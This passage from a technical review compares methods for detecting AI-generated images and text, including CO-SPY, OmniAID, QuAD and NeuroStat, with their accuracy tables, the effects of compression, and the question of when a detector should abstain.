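| Fake B | 2 | 4 | 3 | −4 | −1 | 1.4 |
| Fake C | −1 | 4 | 1.5 | −4 | −2.5 | −1.3 |
| Photo D | −3 | −4 | −3.5 | −4 | −3.5 | −3.1 |
| Photo E | −2 | −4 | −3 | −4 | −3 | −2.2 |
| Photo F | 1 | −4 | −1.5 | −4 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| **Correct** | 4 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

On clean files, the average gets all six right because the two detectors make their mistakes on different images. After recompression, it gets only three right, one fewer than the content score alone. The last column uses weights of 0.1 for the artifact score and 0.9 for the content score when a file is heavily compressed, which brings the total back to four. It can't reach six because recompression removed the artifact evidence that had corrected the content detector's two mistakes.

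A lower cut-off would also fix the average here, because all the artifact scores fell to the same value. In practice the scores usually become noisier too, which changing the cut-off can't fix. Suppose the content scores form two bell curves whose centres are two standard deviations apart, so the best possible balanced accuracy is 84%. Averaging them with pure noise of the same spread reduces the separation to 2/√2, or about 1.4 standard deviations, and the best possible balanced accuracy to 76%.

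### Learned weights in image detectors

Cheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *CO-SPY*, first tested existing detectors. Two artifact detectors averaged about 85% accuracy but lost about 17 points when the images were JPEG-compressed at quality 75 to 95. Detectors they class as semantic lost only about two points, but scored around 50% on the latest generators even without compression. Combining the features of NPR and the CLIP-based UnivFD gave roughly the average of the two detectors' results.

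Their own system, CO-SPY, has two new branches. The artifact branch passes an image *x* through Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder to get a copy *x′*, and a conventional network examines the difference |*x′* − *x*|. The other branch takes features from a frozen CLIP-style encoder. A small network computes a weight for each branch from that branch's own features, and the classifier receives the two weighted sets side by side:

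v = [α · v_semantic, β · v_artifact].

During training, α or β was sometimes set to zero so that the classifier couldn't rely on one branch alone. The table gives average accuracies over 14 generators, with random JPEG compression at quality 75 to 95.

| Version | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| CLIP branch alone | 83.6% |
| Artifact branch alone | 76.1% |
| Fixed average of the two scores | 84.3% |
| Features joined without weights | 81.2% |
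| Features joined with learned weights | 87.7% |

The fixed average barely beats the CLIP branch, and joining the features without weights does worse than that branch alone. Learned weights add four points, but about half of this gain comes from one early latent diffusion model, on which accuracy rises from 66% to 95%. On three of the 14 generators, the full system does worse than its CLIP branch. Accuracy falls most on a version of the generator Playground, from 72.9% to 64.9%. Average precision there is almost unchanged (85.2% and 85.0%), so the full system ranks the images about as well as the CLIP branch does, and the fall in accuracy comes mostly from the cut-off.

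The complete detector stays fairly accurate as JPEG quality falls from 95 to 75. That test doesn't measure the branches separately, so it can't show whether the weights shift towards CLIP as compression gets stronger. Its compression is also much weaker than the strongest found on Facebook.

AIDE also uses both kinds of features but is less robust to compression than CO-SPY. *CO-SPY* compares the two systems trained on the same images. On the paper's own benchmark, compression lowered AIDE's accuracy from 85.2% to 74.6% and CO-SPY's from 91.5% to 87.1%.

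Cheng and colleagues give the number of fingers on a hand as an example of a semantic feature, but they measure only whether the CLIP branch labels images correctly, not whether it detects fingers. Their closest evidence comes from three older diffusion models that work directly on pixels, where the CLIP branch averaged 81% and the artifact branch 71%. They attribute this gap to visible inconsistencies in low-quality images. Coarse statistical traces, which frozen encoders also pick up, would explain it equally well.

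Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *OmniAID*, try to separate the two kinds of evidence through the training data. They split CLIP's weight matrices into a large part, which they freeze, and a small remainder, which they replace with trained "experts". The artifact expert learns to distinguish photographs from autoencoder copies of the same photographs, so content is almost no help. Each semantic expert learns from real and generated images of one subject group. For a new image, a router chooses semantic experts according to the subject, and the network runs with the weights

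W = W_frozen + W_artifact + Σ gᵢWᵢ,

where gᵢ is the router's weight for semantic expert *i*. The table shows accuracy with different sets of experts. All of them trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 images from GenImage, and Chameleon is the collection from online art communities.

| Experts in use | GenImage | Chameleon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People and animals | 84.4% | 58.9% |
| Objects and scenes | 85.2% | 59.0% |
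| Artifact | 83.3% | 60.9% |
| Both semantic experts | 92.2% | 66.1% |
| People and animals, artifact | 91.9% | 68.1% |
| Objects and scenes, artifact | 93.5% | 70.8% |
| All three | 95.9% | 77.4% |

Removing the artifact expert reduces performance the most, by 11 points on Chameleon. On GenImage, though, two semantic experts do about as well as one semantic expert paired with the artifact expert. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from having more experts rather than from mixing two kinds of evidence, although the mixed pairs score two to five points higher on Chameleon.

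The artifact expert's name is accurate, because the images in each of its training pairs have nearly the same content. The semantic experts' name is less accurate, because their training fakes contain ordinary generation traces as well as any visible faults, and GenImage's fakes even differ from its photographs in file format. The router does recognize subjects, and in one version of the system it gives the "human" expert a weight of 0.94 for a picture of a person. But this does not show that the system can detect semantic faults, such as a hand with six fingers.

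The router learns to sort images by subject rather than file quality, and the artifact expert stays fully active however degraded the file is. Even so, the complete system was more accurate than AIDE under blur and under JPEG compression down to quality 70, although neither system had trained on altered images. Guo and colleagues ran this test with all the experts together, so the source of the stability is unknown.

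### Weighting copies by their quality

*Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Guillaro, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) uses file quality directly. Its method, QuAD, combines many copies of one image instead of two kinds of signal, but it addresses the problem in the six-image example. When a picture goes viral, many near-duplicates appear online, cropped, resized and compressed in different ways. QuAD searches for these copies, runs the same detector on each, and estimates how degraded each one is.

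From images with known labels, Guillaro and colleagues learn how the detector's scores for real and fake images spread out at each level of quality. They describe each spread as a bell curve, with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ for real images, and μ₁ and σ₁ for fakes. A raw score *l* then becomes

l̂ = (l − μ₀)²/(2σ₀²) − (l − μ₁)²/(2σ₁²) + ln(σ₀/σ₁).

QuAD adds up the corrected scores and calls the image fake if the total is above zero. In an invented example, both standard deviations are 2. If real images average −3 and fakes average 3 on sharp copies, a raw score of 2 becomes (25 − 1)/8 = 3. If the averages on poor copies are −1 and 0, the same raw score becomes (9 − 4)/8, or about 0.6, so it counts for about a fifth as much.

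They tested QuAD on two collections. AncesTree contains 136,400 files, made by putting 100 photographs and 1,000 fakes through simulated chains of reposting. ReWIND contains 9,646 real web copies of 162 viral images, 75 of them fake. These are balanced accuracies averaged over six detectors:

| Copies used | AncesTree | ReWIND |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One at random | 70.7% | 63.4% |
| The largest | 66.7% | 65.5% |
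| The one with the best estimated quality | 77.3% | 66.1% |
| All, plain average | 73.2% | 63.0% |
| All, QuAD | 81.6% | 70.3% |

QuAD scores 8.4 points higher than the plain average on AncesTree and 7.3 points higher on ReWIND. On AncesTree, choosing the largest copy works worse than choosing one at random, since someone may have compressed a picture heavily and then enlarged it.

Two detectors, DMID and DRCT, account for about three quarters of the gain on ReWIND. DMID's plain average had a balanced accuracy of exactly 50%, so QuAD probably helped it partly by correcting a badly placed cut-off. CO-SPY dropped from 65.7% to 62.3%. Guillaro and colleagues suspect that AncesTree, which supplied the bell curves, doesn't cover the full variety of real sharing. With curves fitted to other ReWIND images, CO-SPY scored 65.4%. ReWIND has only 162 originals, so a change of three points amounts to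 five or six images.

QuAD has no semantic branch and responds to whatever its detector does. It also needs an image that has spread, since ReWIND includes only pictures with at least ten copies. Adding the copies' scores treats the copies as independent evidence, which they aren't. An operator could apply the same correction to a single file's artifact and content scores before adding them, but this experiment didn't test that.

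### Word probabilities and context

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Global Scalars*, present a text detector called NeuroStat, in which one small language model feeds two branches. The probability branch receives the log-probability of every token in order, so a short machine-written passage can stand out instead of disappearing into an average. The contextual branch uses the model's internal representation of the text. A gate multiplies the probability features by

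1 + sigmoid(Ws),

where *s* contains the model's average uncertainty and the average log rank of the tokens, W is a learned set of weights, and the sigmoid function returns a number between 0 and 1. The multiplier therefore always lies between 1 and 2. It can amplify the probability evidence but never silence it, so an attacker can't switch that evidence off by changing the text's overall statistics. In the six-image example, by contrast, the system needed to turn the artifact score down. NeuroStat's final classifier can still learn to do that. Removing the "1 +" from the gate lowered the AUC from 0.834 to 0.797.

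These AUCs come from MOSAIC, a benchmark of 16,000 human texts, each paired with a rewrite by one of six recent language models. The rewriting instructions cover eight types of attack, four of which appear below.

| Attack | Probability branch | Contextual branch | Both, no gate | Full system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changes aimed at word statistics | 0.760 | 0.700 | 0.762 | 0.805 |
| Paraphrase and polishing | 0.660 | 0.700 | 0.715 | 0.773 |
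| Repeated translation | 0.640 | 0.710 | 0.734 | 0.773 |
| Look-alike or invisible characters | 0.655 | 0.600 | 0.667 | 0.712 |
| Average of all eight types | 0.746 | 0.749 | 0.788 | 0.834 |

The branches fail on different attacks. Choosing the better branch for each type of attack would give an average AUC of 0.770, and even the version without a gate does slightly better. But when the full system uses a newer and larger language model, its average falls to 0.781, a bigger drop than removing the gate causes. At a false positive rate of 5%, either version catches about 58% of the AI texts.

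Li and colleagues say that the contextual branch captures what a text says, but the evidence they give as examples consists of stock phrases such as "delve into". Meaning also can't help much on MOSAIC, because every AI text restates a human one, and GPT-4o rated the rewrites 4.0 to 4.9 out of 5 for keeping the meaning. If both texts in a pair say nearly the same thing, the branch must rely mostly on how they are written. The human texts in MOSAIC are unaltered, so the rewriting may also have added cues, as DIPPER did in Shill and Nandi's tests.

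### When to give no verdict

Boato and colleagues object that combined scores hide which evidence produced them. They propose a coordinating program that first examines an item's metadata and online history, then chooses suitable tools, such as a shadow test, and reports its confidence. When the evidence is weak or the tools disagree, the program should escalate the case without giving a verdict. They argue that this is safer because a false alarm can damage a reputation or influence a court. Their article includes no experiments, so it doesn't estimate how many items would stay undecided.

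As a rough estimate from the bell curves at the start of this section, with equal numbers of real and fake items, the content score alone misclassifies 16% of items if it must judge everything. If the system declines to judge items within one standard deviation of the cut-off, it misclassifies only about 4% of those it judges but leaves 48% undecided. A platform with 10,000 uploads a day would have to send about 4,800 of them to human reviewers. If the content score is averaged with noise, reaching the same error rate means leaving 85% undecided.

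Abstaining whenever the detectors disagree can also discard correct detections. In the six-image example, the artifact detector labels every recompressed file real, so a system with this rule could answer only "real" or "undecided". It would leave fakes A and B undecided, although the content detector identified both correctly, and would pass fake C as real. Disagreement is most likely on the files where content evidence is most useful, so a system needs to consider file quality before abstaining.

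Boato and colleagues point to conformal prediction, a statistical method that can guarantee a limit on errors. The guarantee depends on new items resembling those used to set the limit, and an unfamiliar kind of laundering breaks that assumption. A forger could also deliberately degrade a fake until the system abstains from classifying it. Someone would then have to find an earlier copy or check the facts, and the time available for that work limits how often the system can abstain.
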